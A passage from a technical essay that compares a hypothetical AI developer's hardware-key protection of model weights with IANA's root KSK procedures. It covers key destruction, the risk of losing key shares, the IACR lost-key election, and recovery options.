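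Staff first shut down the servers and clear their memory. For each site's HSMs, they then follow IANA's procedure for retired keys: activate the module, delete the key, check that it is gone, make new backups of any keys still in use, destroy the old backups and deactivate the module. The developer can deal with its eight HSMs and four smartcards at a regular signing, as PTI did with two old modules at the ceremony described in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026).

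Until the second site has finished, the model can still be recovered. PTI keeps a retired KSK for at least 30 days before destroying it, and a similar delay would give the developer time to change its mind. The developer should also collect the recovery shares in case someone later finds a forgotten backup. The destruction does not affect a data key that somebody has already copied from a server.

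### Losing the key

If every HSM failed, the developer would need five of the seven shares to read its backups. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that fewer than five survive is 0.38%, or about 1 in 266. This combines a 0.36% chance of losing exactly three shares with a 0.02% chance of losing four or more.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all the holders received the same type of smartcard on the same day. Davies pointed out in 2021 that smartcards don't last forever and that PTI had not tested its share holders' cards since 2010. The yearly check that holders still have their cards doesn't show that the cards work. Davies suggested bringing the holders together every five to ten years to test their cards and issue new ones. The developer should do the same, starting with a five-year interval.

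Davies also questioned whether PTI's backups were useful at all, since they are in the same buildings as the HSMs and few disasters would destroy one and spare the other. The developer's smartcards have the same weakness against fire, which is why there are two sites. The smartcards are more useful against a fault that erases every HSM of one hardware model, such as a bad firmware update.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, lost an election result because it had no spare key shares. Decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one had lost theirs, according to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had to nullify the election.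 The association could ask its members to vote again, but a developer in the same position would have to retrain the model.

Losing the KSK would be less final because the root zone is public and nobody needs the old key to read it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), PTI generates a new KSK, which then signs the root's key set. Operators who don't install the new key in time suffer an outage, but no DNS data is lost.

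A new wrapping key can't decrypt a data key that the old one encrypted, and a new data key can't decrypt the old checkpoint. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 32-byte keys, so guessing is hopeless. In the developer's design, the key that resembles the KSK is the rule-signing key. If the developer lost it but still had the wrapping key, three officers could load the public half of a replacement into the online HSMs.

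If all the HSMs failed on a working day, the developer might still be able to save the model, because hundreds of servers would have the weights in memory until they restarted. But the developer has approved only programs that never let the weights out, so it would need to have approved another program in advance that encrypts the weights in memory under a new rescue key. An attacker who could choose that key could use the program to steal the model, so the developer would have to fix the key's public half at a ceremony and guard its private half as carefully as the wrapping key.
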